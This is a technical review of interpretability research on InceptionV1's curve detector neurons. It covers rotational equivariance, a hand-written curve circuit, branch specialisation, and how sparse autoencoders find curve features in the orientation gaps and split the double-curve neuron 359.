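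That result supports the idea that a small circuit can produce most of a neuron's behaviour, but it is one of the clearest cases. Other neurons lost their original behaviour much sooner. Hamblin and colleagues also found that, in all the classifiers they tested, including InceptionV1, choosing grids by the size of their weights worked less well than choosing them by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the neuron. They sampled neurons at random rather than singling out curve neurons, but their results are still a reason not to assume that the largest weights are the most important.

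### Rotated copies of one circuit

Once researchers understand the weights of one curve neuron, they know roughly what to expect of the others. If one neuron prefers an arc turned by 90 degrees relative to another's, its early inputs also prefer orientations turned by 90 degrees, and the arc of positive weights turns with them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this as a case of equivariance, which they write as

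f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve family, x is an image, g is a rotation, and f(x) lists the responses of the curve neurons at the centre of rotation. Suppose ten neurons have preferred orientations exactly 36 degrees apart. If the image turns by 36 degrees, each response moves to the next neuron in the list. Rotating the image and then reading the neurons therefore gives the same list as reading them first and then shifting the list by one place.

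The matching rule for the weights is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T rotates everything by the same angle, including the positions in the grid. The weights between an early and a later neuron thus depend on their relative orientation, not on where either one lies on the circle.

To make the rule easy to see, Olah and colleagues illustrated it with four curve neurons that had clean weights and were spaced 90 degrees apart. Each received excitation from the early neuron of the same orientation and inhibition from the opposite one, and the spatial pattern rotated from one neuron to the next. Because they picked clear cases, the example does not show how well the rule fits the rest of the family. A 90-degree turn is also the easiest case because it moves every position on a square grid exactly onto another. A 36-degree turn leaves some positions off the grid, so even an ideal copy would have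 to spread its weights differently.

The real family follows the rule only approximately. Its neurons are unevenly spaced, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing. A neuron may also have slightly different connections or respond to an extra stimulus. Anyone who studies one neuron and assumes the rest are copies will miss these exceptions.

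Convolution makes a neuron compute the same thing at every position, but nothing in InceptionV1's architecture requires rotated copies. The network learned to repeat its curve circuit at different angles during training, presumably because photographs contain curves at many angles. Training also produced rotated families of line neurons that repeat after 180 degrees, variants of colour neurons for different hues, and mirror-image pairs, which become common in the middle layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes the transformer's ring of curve features as rotational equivariance too.

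Olah and colleagues then trained a network with equivariance partly built in. Half of its neurons came in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond the same way at every rotation. They had not tuned the network and it classified images very badly, but its version of mixed3b still contained curve neurons and counterparts of InceptionV1's boundary and fur neurons. They considered this a successful prediction. The design forced the rotated copies, so they are not evidence in themselves. The experiment does support the idea that a curve template also forms under quite different constraints, but the researchers judged the likeness by eye in a single network.

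### A curve detector written by hand

If Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) had understood the circuit correctly, they should have been able to write one themselves. *Curve Circuits* presents such a network, called an "artificial artificial neural network". Chris Olah made the original version, setting the weights from his understanding of the algorithm and not consulting the trained network's weights while doing so. Cammarata expanded it for the article.

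The algorithm follows the stages described above, from Gabor filters to rough lines, then proper lines and early curves, and finally full curves. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but someone writing it by hand would have far fewer separate decisions to make because of the rotated copies.

To compare the two networks, the group showed both of them drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations and plotted the activations. The hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones across that range. This shows that the proposed algorithm can produce curve neurons, and that nothing else is needed to explain their basic preference for orientation and curvature. The test is demanding because a mistaken or vague account would probably not have produced a working detector.

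Agreement between the hand-written and trained neurons on plain drawings does not prove that the trained network computes its responses in exactly this way. The two can still differ on photographs, and they do in at least one respect, since the hand-written neurons do not handle varied colours and textures as the trained ones do. Some of the smaller weights that the simple account omits may help with this. Colour-contrast neurons, for example, excite line neurons when the colour changes across the line and inhibit them when it changes along the line. The trained network's weights are better evidence that it uses the proposed algorithm, because they show the same excitation along the arc and the same inhibition from opposing curves.

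The match could be tested on photographs by replacing the natural neurons with the hand-written ones and measuring the classifier's performance. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, reports that inserting the hand-written neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but this is a brief second-hand summary without a figure. Even a high figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy the network loses when the curve neurons are removed. If it loses little, a poor imitation would also appear to recover most of the performance.

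### Why the curves share a branch

*Branch Specialization* counts 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including neurons for double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in the 5×5 branch, which has only a fifth of the layer's neurons. If neurons of each type were spread at random over the branches, the probability of this arrangement would be less than 1 in 10²⁰.

The calculation treats the 30 neurons as independent, although many share components and would tend to form together. Even so, chance is not a plausible explanation. Filter size is a better one, because larger filters help detect larger shapes.

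The article answers this objection by comparing mixed3b with mixed3a. The two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features, but the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curve neurons. It specialises in colour instead, and contains all nine of the layer's neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. So filter size alone does not determine what a branch specialises in. It may still have mattered in mixed3b, since early curves are smaller and a 3×3 filter may be enough for them.

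The article proposes a feedback loop during training. Once some of the branch's 32 narrow channels carry lines and early curves, another curve neuron is easy to add, and each new curve neuron increases the pressure to keep lines and early curves in those channels. This would explain why neurons that need the same inputs end up together, but nobody has observed the loop in the curve branch.

AlexNet provides indirect support. Its first layer has two branches, and one reliably specialises in black-and-white edges and the other in colour, even after retraining. A similar division appears in the weights of networks whose first layers have no branches, so branches may reveal a grouping that would exist anyway. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found that learned features in later layers also concentrate in particular branches. In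 mixed4a, the features he found in the 5×5 branch were complex geometric shapes, as *Branch Specialization* had suggested. He gives examples rather than a full count, but his results suggest that specialisation is not just a product of treating single neurons as features.

### What the network builds from curves

Neurons in the same layer do not take input from one another. The mixed3b neurons that detect circles, spirals and S-shapes therefore take input from the early curve detectors in mixed3a, while the detectors for larger curves in mixed3b provide input to mixed4a. Boundary neurons in mixed3b combine several cues, and curves are not the most important one. They rely heavily on neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that is common where an object stands in front of a blurred background.

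A circle neuron has positive weights for each curve orientation where that piece of the circle should be. Arcs that bend downwards have positive weights in the upper part of the grid, arcs that bend upwards have them in the lower part, and so on around the centre. In what the circuits group calls an evolute neuron, each orientation is on the opposite side, so the curves face away from the centre. Both types combine many orientations, so their response hardly changes when the image rotates.

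Olah and colleagues found this arrangement at several sizes. Small curves in conv2d2 form small circles in mixed3a, early curves in mixed3a form medium evolutes in mixed3b, and the curve neurons of mixed3b form large circles and evolutes in mixed4a. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) studied a later network and identified channels that sum a smaller and a larger version of the same feature. Removing these channels harmed recognition of enlarged images slightly more than removing other channels did.

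Hamblin and colleagues tested the same idea of assembly on an AlexNet neuron that responds to concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations and isolated the connections behind the neuron's response to one arc. The reduced circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. A second circuit, isolated for a different orientation, shared less than 10% of its connections with the first. This circle neuron therefore appears to combine separate curve circuits. Right-angled corners inhibited it, so it would not respond to a square as it does to a circle.

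Such uses are evidence that the curve neurons detect curves, since it would be odd for later neurons to arrange them into circles and spirals if they mainly detected some texture that often accompanies curves. But as features become more complex, it becomes harder to say which neurons belong to the curve family. On a radial tuning curve, neuron 4a:406 in mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with unexplained responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The circuits group therefore preferred to describe it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, but acknowledged that choosing between an abstract curve and a real object is partly a matter of judgement.

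## How a sparse autoencoder finds the missing orientations

The circuits group's 2020 study says that the ten curve neurons in mixed3b together span all orientations, but it also notes two large gaps at the top of their radial tuning chart and smaller ones at the bottom.

Both statements can be true because a neuron responds to a range of orientations but prefers only one. Suppose that each neuron's tuning curve is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. This width is a round number for illustration, not a measurement. A curve that is x degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation then produces a response of

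r(x) = exp(−x² / (2 · 30²))

as a fraction of the neuron's maximum. Ten evenly spaced neurons would have preferences 36 degrees apart. Every curve would then lie within 18 degrees of some neuron's preference and would excite that neuron to at least 84% of its maximum. In the middle of a 60-degree gap, the two nearest neurons reach only 61%, and in the middle of a 90-degree gap only 32%. So the family can respond to every orientation and still respond weakly to some of them.

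The spacings between neighbouring neurons add up to 360 degrees, so wide gaps in one part of the circle mean the neurons are closer together elsewhere. The circuits group thought that double curve neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill the gaps.

If the neuron is the right unit of analysis, the network lacks a dedicated detector for the curve orientations that no single neuron prefers. But if a feature can be any direction in activation space, the layer might still represent those orientations through combinations of neighbouring neurons that respond most strongly to them.

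### A direction that peaks between two neurons

If two neurons have the Gaussian tuning above, one preferring 0 degrees and the other 60, adding their responses gives a direction that peaks between them, without any training. At 0 degrees the first neuron gives 1 and the second 0.14, for a total of 1.14, and the total is the same at 60 degrees. At 30 degrees each gives 0.61, for a total of 1.21. An encoder can use its constant cᵢ to set a threshold near 1.14, so that the resulting feature fires only between the two preferred orientations.

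| Orientation of the curve | Neuron preferring 0° | Neuron preferring 60° | Sum | Sum minus 1.14, after the ReLU | Sum with inhibition from outer neighbours, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.88 | 0.32 | 1.21 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 30° | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| 45° | 0.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
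| 60° | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold works only if all curves are equally strong. A bolder curve at 0 degrees that excites both neurons 30% more gives a sum of 1.48, so the feature fires at 0.34, more than four times its response to an ordinary curve in the middle of the gap. A slightly faint curve at 30 degrees gives a sum below the threshold, so the feature does not fire.

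No choice of weights on these two neurons solves this problem. The pattern at 30 degrees, (0.61, 0.61), is a scaled-down sum of the patterns at 0 and 60 degrees, so any weighted sum that is positive at 30 degrees is also positive at one or both of the other orientations. A bold enough curve at that orientation will pass any threshold.

Suppose the family also has neurons that prefer −60 and 120 degrees, the next ones out on either side, and the feature gives each a weight of −8.4. A curve at 0 degrees excites the −60-degree neuron a little, and the large negative weight makes this enough to cancel the rest of the sum. A curve at 30 degrees hardly excites either outer neuron, so the feature's response to it drops little. The last column of the table shows a clear peak in the gap. The feature needs no threshold, so it works for both faint and bold curves. However, such large weights also magnify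 any noise in the outer neurons.

A wide gap requires negative weights. With this tuning width, once the two preferences are more than about 66 degrees apart, the plain sum is lower in the middle of the gap than at either end. A threshold on the sum would then select the orientations the neurons already prefer.

A sparse autoencoder learns from activation vectors and gets no information about orientation, but it can still find the gap direction because that direction lowers its L1 penalty. If its dictionary contains only the two neuron directions, it has to use both at strength 0.61 to reconstruct the pattern for a curve at 30 degrees, which gives a penalty of 1.21λ. A third direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs the same pattern alone at strength 0.86, which lowers the penalty by 29%, to 0.86λ. If photographs contain enough curves near that orientation, this reduction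 justifies a dictionary entry for the third direction.

The same reasoning applies to the curve at 15 degrees. The autoencoder can now describe it as a mixture of the first neuron's direction and the new one, at a penalty of 1.02λ. Giving the curve its own direction would lower the penalty to 0.94λ. Each further dictionary entry lowers the penalty by less, and how many the autoencoder ends up with depends partly on the size of its dictionary and on what else it could use the entries for. Fel and colleagues make a related argument that the division of curves into many features is an artefact of the method.

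### Training on InceptionV1

Gorton presented the search for missing curve features at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and revised the paper that September. The revision kept the original experiments but added an appendix that overturned their assumption that a feature stays within one branch of a layer.

Gorton first had to check that the network matched the one the circuits group had studied. The group had used InceptionV1 in the software framework TensorFlow, while Gorton used a copy that the Lucent library had converted to another framework, PyTorch. This copy had errors, which Gorton traced to local response normalisation, a step that divides each channel's value by a measure of the activity in neighbouring channels.

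The curve neurons helped to confirm the correction. In the GitHub discussion of the fix, liv0617 (2024), evidently Gorton's account, explained that the bug was hard to test for because it changed the model without breaking it completely. The faulty version's responses to drawn curves looked very different from the plots published in 2020, but the corrected version reproduced those plots. Gorton's neuron plots are therefore not quite an independent replication of the old ones, since their agreement was also used to test whether the copy was right. The fix also rested on an inspection of the original model's parameters. The comparison of plots involved only neurons, so it could not have favoured any particular result for the autoencoder.

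Gorton then collected activation vectors from the ImageNet training photographs, taking ten positions from each image (out of 784 in mixed3b). Most positions in a photograph, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, and with a uniform sample the autoencoder would have trained mostly on them. Gorton therefore made the chance of choosing a position proportional to the size of its activation vector.

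An autoencoder trained this way gives strong edges, textures and shapes more weight than they have in an average photograph. This should suit the study of curves, because strong responses from the curve neurons are rare. If anything, it slightly disadvantages the orientations in the gaps. In the two-neuron example, the activation vector has a length of 1.01 for a curve at 0 degrees but only 0.86 for one at 30 degrees, so the second is less likely to enter the sample. Other neurons in the layer also contribute to the length, so the real effect is smaller.

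Training used 5 billion vectors in total. Ten positions from each of about 1.2 million images make about 12 million vectors, so training must have used each one several hundred times. Gorton puts the number of passes through the data at about 500.

The settings differed from layer to layer. The expansion factor is the number of dictionary entries per neuron.

| Layer | Part used | Neurons | Penalty λ | Expansion factor | Dictionary entries |
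|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 0.0000001 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 0.000005 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 0.000005 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 0.0000035 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 0.0000035 | 8 | 768 |

These small values of λ can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the activations. If all activations double, the squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so the same λ has a weaker effect. Anthropic therefore rescales each dataset so that its vectors have a standard average length, and recommends a λ of around 5 for data on that scale. Gorton does not report the scale of the vectors, so readers cannot compare Gorton's values of λ with Anthropic's.

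For mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained the autoencoders on a single branch of each layer to save computation. In mixed3b this was the 5×5 branch, a choice that looked reasonable because that branch contains all the curve-related neurons counted in *Branch Specialization*. With eight entries per neuron, an autoencoder for the whole layer would have needed 3,840 entries instead of 768.

Gorton also followed Anthropic in scaling each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, which Anthropic considered the most important improvement to its training method. With its earlier method, large dictionaries often contained many dead features, which never activate, or many nearly identical ones. After the changes, less than 1% of the features were dead.

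Near-duplicates would be a particular problem in a study of curve features, because two dictionary entries with almost the same direction would look like neighbouring curve features on a chart when the autoencoder had learned one feature twice. Anthropic tested its method on language models, so its results do not guarantee that Gorton's dictionaries were free of duplicates.

### Features in the gaps

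To see what the curve features respond to, Gorton showed the network drawn curves at a range of orientations and radii, as the circuits group had done for the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no neuron in the family covered.

The matches with curve neurons are a useful check on the method, because the autoencoder's loss does not favour directions that line up with single neurons. Rotating all the activation vectors and dictionary directions together would leave both the reconstruction error and the penalty unchanged. If the autoencoder still learns directions that behave like the curve neurons, it has found them in the data. This makes it easier to trust the features in the gaps, which came from the same training run and respond in the same way to the same drawings.

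The chart gives activations in standard deviations, which makes rare features look stronger. Suppose a feature has the same strength whenever it fires. If it fires at 11% of positions, as the curve neuron 3b:379 does, that strength is about 3 standard deviations. If it fires at only 1% of positions, the same strength is about 10 standard deviations. The L1 penalty encourages features to fire rarely, so a curve feature can have a longer petal than a neuron without carrying a stronger signal in absolute terms. The claim about gaps is unaffected because it depends on the direction of the petals, which is the same in any unit.

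The way such charts summarise many drawings in a single number can also change how they look. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* takes the highest activation over all patches of an image, then the highest over all images whose curves have the same angle, so one drawing that happens to excite a feature strongly is enough to produce a long petal. Because the curve neurons of InceptionV1 respond so unevenly to small changes in a drawing, a chart of maximum values would tend to make them look more reliable than they are.

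Gorton does not say how many new curve features the autoencoder found, but plots a selection of them and writes that they fill "several gaps". Gorton also reports no reconstruction score, so readers cannot tell how much of the branch's activity the dictionary captures or how many features it typically uses at once.

A researcher can get fewer active features by accepting a less accurate reconstruction. In Anthropic's tests on a one-layer language model, raising the sparsity penalty λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20, but the share of the activity that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose from 3% to 13%. Without the same figures for mixed3b, it's hard to tell how accurately the dictionary containing the curve features reconstructs the branch's activity.

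The best outside support comes from Fel and colleagues, who in 2026 compared neurons and autoencoder features on drawn curves. Their Top-k autoencoder has no L1 penalty. It calculates a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature fired for a narrow range of orientations, and together the features also filled most of the gaps between the neurons' orientations. The result therefore does not depend on the L1 penalty that Gorton used.

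The two-neuron example shows why a Top-k rule produces narrow wedges. Suppose the autoencoder has three directions, one for each neuron and one halfway between them, and keeps only the highest score. For a curve at 0 degrees, the first neuron's direction scores 1 and the halfway direction 0.80, so the halfway feature is inactive. It is active only for curves between about 17 and 43 degrees. Multiplying all the responses by the same amount does not change the order of the scores, so these boundaries are the same for faint and bold curves. Competition between features therefore produces a narrow wedge, which the threshold could not. Real Top-k autoencoders keep many features at once, so neighbouring curve features can overlap more than they do here.

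### What the curve plots leave open

Gorton reasonably calls the paper "a very early report" and presents its results as examples, without trying to show systematically that they are typical. The plots show that the autoencoder learned directions that respond to drawn curves in the gaps. But such directions exist whenever neighbouring neurons have broad enough tuning, as the two-neuron example shows, so a researcher could write one down by hand. It is more interesting that the autoencoder learned them from photographs, with no information about curves.

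The result would be even more convincing if the same orientations reappeared after training from a different random starting point, or with a dictionary half or twice the size. If the network has a fixed set of curve features, the petals should stay roughly where they are. If the autoencoder is dividing up a continuous range, they could shift from run to run or multiply as the dictionary grows. Gorton does not report such a comparison for the features in the gaps.

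The evidence for these particular features consists of drawings, which can't rule out a second function for the features, just as they couldn't for the neurons. Gorton also used photographs to interpret features in general, but the paper doesn't report a study of any gap feature nearly as thorough as the circuits group's study of 3b:379.

There is also no causal test of whether later layers use these features. The features describe the activity in mixed3b, but they could describe it well without picking out the parts that later layers use. Anthropic ran preliminary experiments of this kind in a four-layer language model. The researchers set a feature's activation to zero or doubled it, passed the altered vector on to the later layers, and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Changes along the feature directions generally had more effect than other changes of the same size,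 which suggests that the language model uses those directions.

A similar experiment in InceptionV1 could remove a gap feature wherever it is active and measure the effect on the circle neurons in mixed4a, which need curves at every orientation. But the result would be easy to misread. In the two-neuron example, the halfway direction has a dot product of 0.71 with each neuron's direction, so removing it also removes activity from both neurons. For a curve at exactly 30 degrees, it would remove all of their activity. If the circle neurons then responded less, this might only show that they depend on the two curve neurons, which is not in doubt.

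A better comparison would hold the total change in the two neurons fixed and vary how it is split between them. If mixed4a takes a plain weighted sum of the two neurons, an even split should have only the effect that the two weights predict. If a later neuron responds specifically when both are moderately active, as the encoder of the gap feature does, the combination has a distinct role in the network itself. Researchers could also look for such neurons in the weights from mixed3b to mixed4a. Until someone does this, "curve feature" is best understood as a name for a direction that responds cleanly to curves, whatever its role in the network. Whether such features imply superposition is a separate question that depends on how their directions are arranged.

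### Do curve features stay in one branch?

Gorton trained on one branch because Gorton expected the network to represent a feature with the smallest filter that can capture it. The neurons representing a feature would then all be in the branch with filters of that size. *Branch Specialization* seemed to support this, but its evidence came from labelling whole neurons, so a curve feature could still have many smaller weights on the other 384 neurons.

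In the appendix added to the revised paper, Gorton tested the assumption by training an autoencoder on all of mixed3b. For each learned direction, Gorton calculated what share of the positive weights was in the 5×5 branch. The shares ranged from nearly 0 to about 80%, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated.

The 5×5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons. The score appears to compare the lengths of weight vectors, so a feature with equal weights on all 480 neurons would score √(96/480), or about 45%. If the score compares squared lengths instead, the same feature would score 20%. The leading features score far above both figures, so curve features are concentrated in this branch.

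The same distinction affects the estimate of how much a branch autoencoder misses. For a feature that scores 80%, 36% of the squared length lies outside the branch on the first reading and 20% on the second. Since 80% was the highest score in the layer, a typical curve feature has a larger share outside the 5×5 branch.

Gorton concluded that the original features remain valid, but an autoencoder for one branch misses other features because they overlap across branches. That seems right for the curve features. Their responses to drawn curves depend only on the branch's 96 neurons, so adding the other 384 doesn't change them. But their directions are incomplete if the full features include neurons outside the branch. The appendix includes no tuning curves for the whole-layer features, so it doesn't show whether they fill the same gaps.

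Bozoukov, whose study appeared at a workshop of the 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, avoided the problem by training on whole layers from the start. He studied mixed4a to mixed4e, the five layers that follow mixed3b. His Top-k (k-sparse) autoencoders kept 32 features active at each position and had 16 dictionary entries per neuron. They used the same weights for the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the number of dead features. He trained each one on about a billion vectors. Like Gorton, he took ten positions from each image, but he always chose the ten with the largest activations.

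Bozoukov found that features tend to rely more on one branch without being confined to it. In mixed4d, features for parts of animals mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on the 5×5 branch, and colour features drew much of their weight from the 1×1 branch. He also traced a chain of connected features. Two features in mixed4b, for animals facing left and animals facing right, feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d. He reports that all of these features draw their largest contribution from the 5×5 branch of their layer.

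Some of these scores are weak evidence of specialisation. The animal-face feature in mixed4c has about 40% of its length in the 5×5 branch, which Bozoukov interprets as specialisation in that branch. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so if the figure is a ratio of lengths, a feature spread evenly over the layer would score √(64/512), or about 35%. The scores for animal parts in mixed4d are better evidence, since most are well above the 35% that an even spread would also give in that layer.

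His study did not include mixed3b, so it does not show how curve features in particular divide between branches. It does show that features commonly spread across branches in the network, and that this also happens with a different type of autoencoder. Gorton's preliminary tests on later layers suggest the same pattern. Mixed4e resembled mixed3b, and in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

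Both studies may overstate the spread, because they measure the weights of the dictionary directions. A dictionary direction has to reconstruct whatever activity usually accompanies its feature. Curves often occur at the edges of objects, for example, so neurons that detect object boundaries through changes in texture are often active at the same positions. The autoencoder can lower its error by giving those neurons some weight in a curve feature's direction, even if they contribute nothing to detecting the curve.

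The encoder weights wᵢ would help to separate the two cases, since they determine which neurons switch the feature on. In Bozoukov's autoencoders they are the same as the dictionary weights, so they provide no independent evidence. Gorton's encoder and dictionary can differ, and comparing them for the curve features would show how far each feature's activation depends on neurons outside the 5×5 branch. A more direct test would be to show the network drawn curves with the other three branches silenced and check whether the whole-layer curve features still respond at the same orientations.

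## How mixed neurons split into separate features

Besides the ten curve neurons, mixed3b contains double curve neurons, each of which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The circuits group thought they help fill the gaps in the curve family. However, a double curve neuron's activation does not show which of its two curves is present, so a later layer needs input from other neurons to distinguish them.

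The weak echoes of curve neurons in earlier layers probably have a different cause. They seem to come from those neurons' small receptive fields, and neurons in mixed3b have much larger ones.

### Why two curves might share a neuron

Gorton thought it natural to suspect superposition in neurons that respond to two such different orientations. Olah and colleagues used the example of cars and dogs to argue that two stimuli can share a neuron with little interference if they seldom occur together, which could explain why superposition might arise here. At any position in a photograph, a boundary normally bends only one way. If two curves each appear independently at 1% of positions, both appear at only one position in 10,000. The real figure is probably lower because one curve leaves little room for the other, although S-shapes and small circles may be exceptions.

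Experiments on small networks give some support to this idea. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features where only one could be active at a time, and those features tended to interfere with each other. Features that always occurred together tended to be represented at right angles. In another version, with a ReLU on the hidden layer, some neurons represented one feature while others in the same network represented several. So mixed3b could plausibly contain both clean curve neurons and double ones.

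The match is imperfect because the small networks tended to learn negative interference, in which one feature lowers the reading of another and a ReLU removes the error. Two curves that excite the same neuron raise each other's readings, and a ReLU alone does not remove that error.

A later neuron can still separate left curves from right curves by using a negative weight. In a simplified layer of three neurons, M is the double curve neuron and responds to both curves, L responds only to the left curve, and R responds only to the right one. With the neurons in the order M, L, R, a left curve produces the activation vector (1, 1, 0) and a right curve produces (1, 0, 1). A later neuron with weights of 1, 1 and −1 then receives 2 from a left curve and 0 from a right curve.

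This toy layer has three neurons for two features, so the reading would be correct even if both curves were present. A shared neuron therefore doesn't prove that a layer has more features than neurons.

### Neuron 359 and the leftover feature

Gorton's main example is neuron 359 in mixed3b, which the circuits group had listed as a double curve neuron and thought likely to be polysemantic. Gorton looked up the three autoencoder features with the largest weights on this neuron. Two were single curve features, which Gorton calls the left and right curves, and the third was a double curve feature.

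If neuron 359 only mixes two curves, two features should be enough to describe it, so Gorton suspected that the third, a double-curve feature, was a failure of the autoencoder. To check, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with higher L1 penalties and looked for the matching features in each. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of both single-curve features rose.

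A higher penalty shrinks the strength of every feature, so the fall in the double curve feature would mean little by itself. The single curve features rose despite this shrinkage, which suggests that activity moved to them from the double curve feature.

The three-neuron layer shows why a stronger penalty would have this effect. Suppose the dictionary has a double curve feature that points along M and one feature for each single curve, and that every feature direction has length 1. The autoencoder can assign M's response to a left curve entirely to the double curve feature, entirely to the left-curve feature, or partly to each. Every row of this table reconstructs the vector (1, 1, 0) exactly.

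| Share of M's response assigned to the double feature | Strength of the left-curve feature | Strength of the double feature | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty is λ times the total strength, so it is lowest when the double feature is absent. From the top of the table to the bottom, the double feature weakens and the single-curve feature strengthens, as in Gorton's experiment. With a small λ, removing the double feature lowers the penalty only slightly, and the autoencoder may do better by keeping it to fit cases where M responds more or less strongly than its companions do. A larger λ increases the reduction in penalty, so the autoencoder is more likely to drop the double feature.

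Gorton's evidence for the trend comes from three autoencoders and one neuron. A feature's maximum activation also comes from the single position that activates it most, so it is weak evidence of how the features share the neuron's ordinary activity. Gorton writes that neuron 359 "primarily decomposes" into the three features but does not report what fraction of its activity they account for.

### Does the penalty reveal the split or impose it?

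If Gorton's suspicion is right, the network represents two single curves, the first autoencoder separated them incompletely, and more sparsity completed the separation. There is some evidence that sparsity can have this effect. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activation vectors from two known features and trained an autoencoder with only one dictionary entry. When the features were positively correlated and the L1 penalty was low, the entry represented mainly one feature but also some of the other. Raising the L1 coefficient λ from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixture.

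But that experiment differs from the case of neuron 359. Curves at very different orientations are more likely to exclude each other than to occur together. When Chanin and colleagues made their two features negatively correlated, the entry took on a negative amount of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not help. They also traced the mixing to a shortage of dictionary entries, and it disappeared when each feature could have its own, but Gorton's dictionary already had an entry for each single curve.

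Alternatively, the network may use the double curve as a feature, and the penalty may split it anyway. A neuron that responds to two different things can be useful. For example, InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and facing right, and later neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and distinguish these neurons from ones that respond to unrelated things. A neuron that responds to either of two curves might similarly help detect a shape that can contain either one. If the two orientations are half a turn apart, the neuron might instead read one component of a continuous curve representation, as Fel and colleagues suggest.

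If the double curve is a real feature, each single curve is a special case of it, and sparse autoencoders have a known problem with special cases. Chanin and colleagues describe a dictionary entry for cities in the United States that fails to fire on New York and Detroit because each of those cities has its own entry. The specific entry also represents what the general one would have, so the autoencoder uses one entry instead of two. They call this feature absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. In neuron 359, absorption would weaken the double curve feature and strengthen the single ones, which is the trend Gorton saw.

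The autoencoder's results cannot distinguish between the two accounts in the three-neuron layer. The activation vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) whether later layers use M as a detector for either curve or only in combination with L and R. The autoencoder trains only on those vectors, so the table applies in both cases. The sweep is therefore good evidence that the L1 penalty favours single curves, but weak evidence that the network does.

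A sparsity penalty can also produce splits where the data contain no separate features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes L1 autoencoders trained on points from a plain circle. Their loss kept falling as they divided the circle among more entries, each active on a smaller part, and levelled off only after dozens of entries. The paper notes that such solutions are not obviously better for interpretation. Fel and colleagues make a similar theoretical argument that, as the limit on active directions tightens, an ordinary autoencoder's best option for a curved structure is to cover it with many single directions, one per region.

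Autoencoders can mix features together when the sparsity penalty is too weak as well as when it is too strong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated vectors from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained autoencoders that used an average of 5, 11 or 18 entries at a time, and only the one with 11 learned the true features. The other two mixed features, and the one with 5 was worse, since every entry in it was affected. The autoencoder with 5 still reconstructed the data better than the true features would have with the same number active, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88.

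These autoencoders set the number of active entries directly instead of using an L1 penalty, but the same lesson applies to Gorton's sweep. A feature that weakens as sparsity rises could be an error that is being removed or a true feature that is being mixed into others. The answer depends on whether the first autoencoder was too dense or already sparse enough, but Gorton does not report how many features any of the three autoencoders used at a time.

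Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to choose the number of active features. They average the overlap between all pairs of dictionary directions, ignoring its sign, and pick the setting with the smallest average. This gave the correct number in their synthetic data, where the true features were at right angles. It might mislead in mixed3b, because neighbouring curve features share neurons and should overlap even in a perfect dictionary.

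### What would settle it

The best place to look is the weights from mixed3b to mixed4a. Olah and colleagues used this kind of evidence to check that later neurons combine ordinary curve neurons into circles and spirals. For neuron 359, the useful comparison is between a later neuron's responses to the full activation pattern of each curve, at each relative position in the later neuron's grid of weights.

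If mixed4a uses the two curves separately, a circle neuron should respond more strongly to the left curve at one place in its grid and to the right curve at another. Because 359 responds to both, the weights on other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted curve in each place, as the −1 did in the three-neuron layer. If mixed4a instead uses the double curve as a unit, some later neurons should respond about equally to both curves at the same place, without this cancellation. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would do this in the three-neuron layer, giving 1 for either curve.

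Gorton does not report such a test. The circle neurons show that later layers distinguish curves by orientation, which makes the single-curve features plausible regardless of the L1 sweep's results, but they do not show that the leftover feature is an error. Some neurons in mixed4a could use the two curves separately while others use them together, in which case neither description of 359 would be complete.

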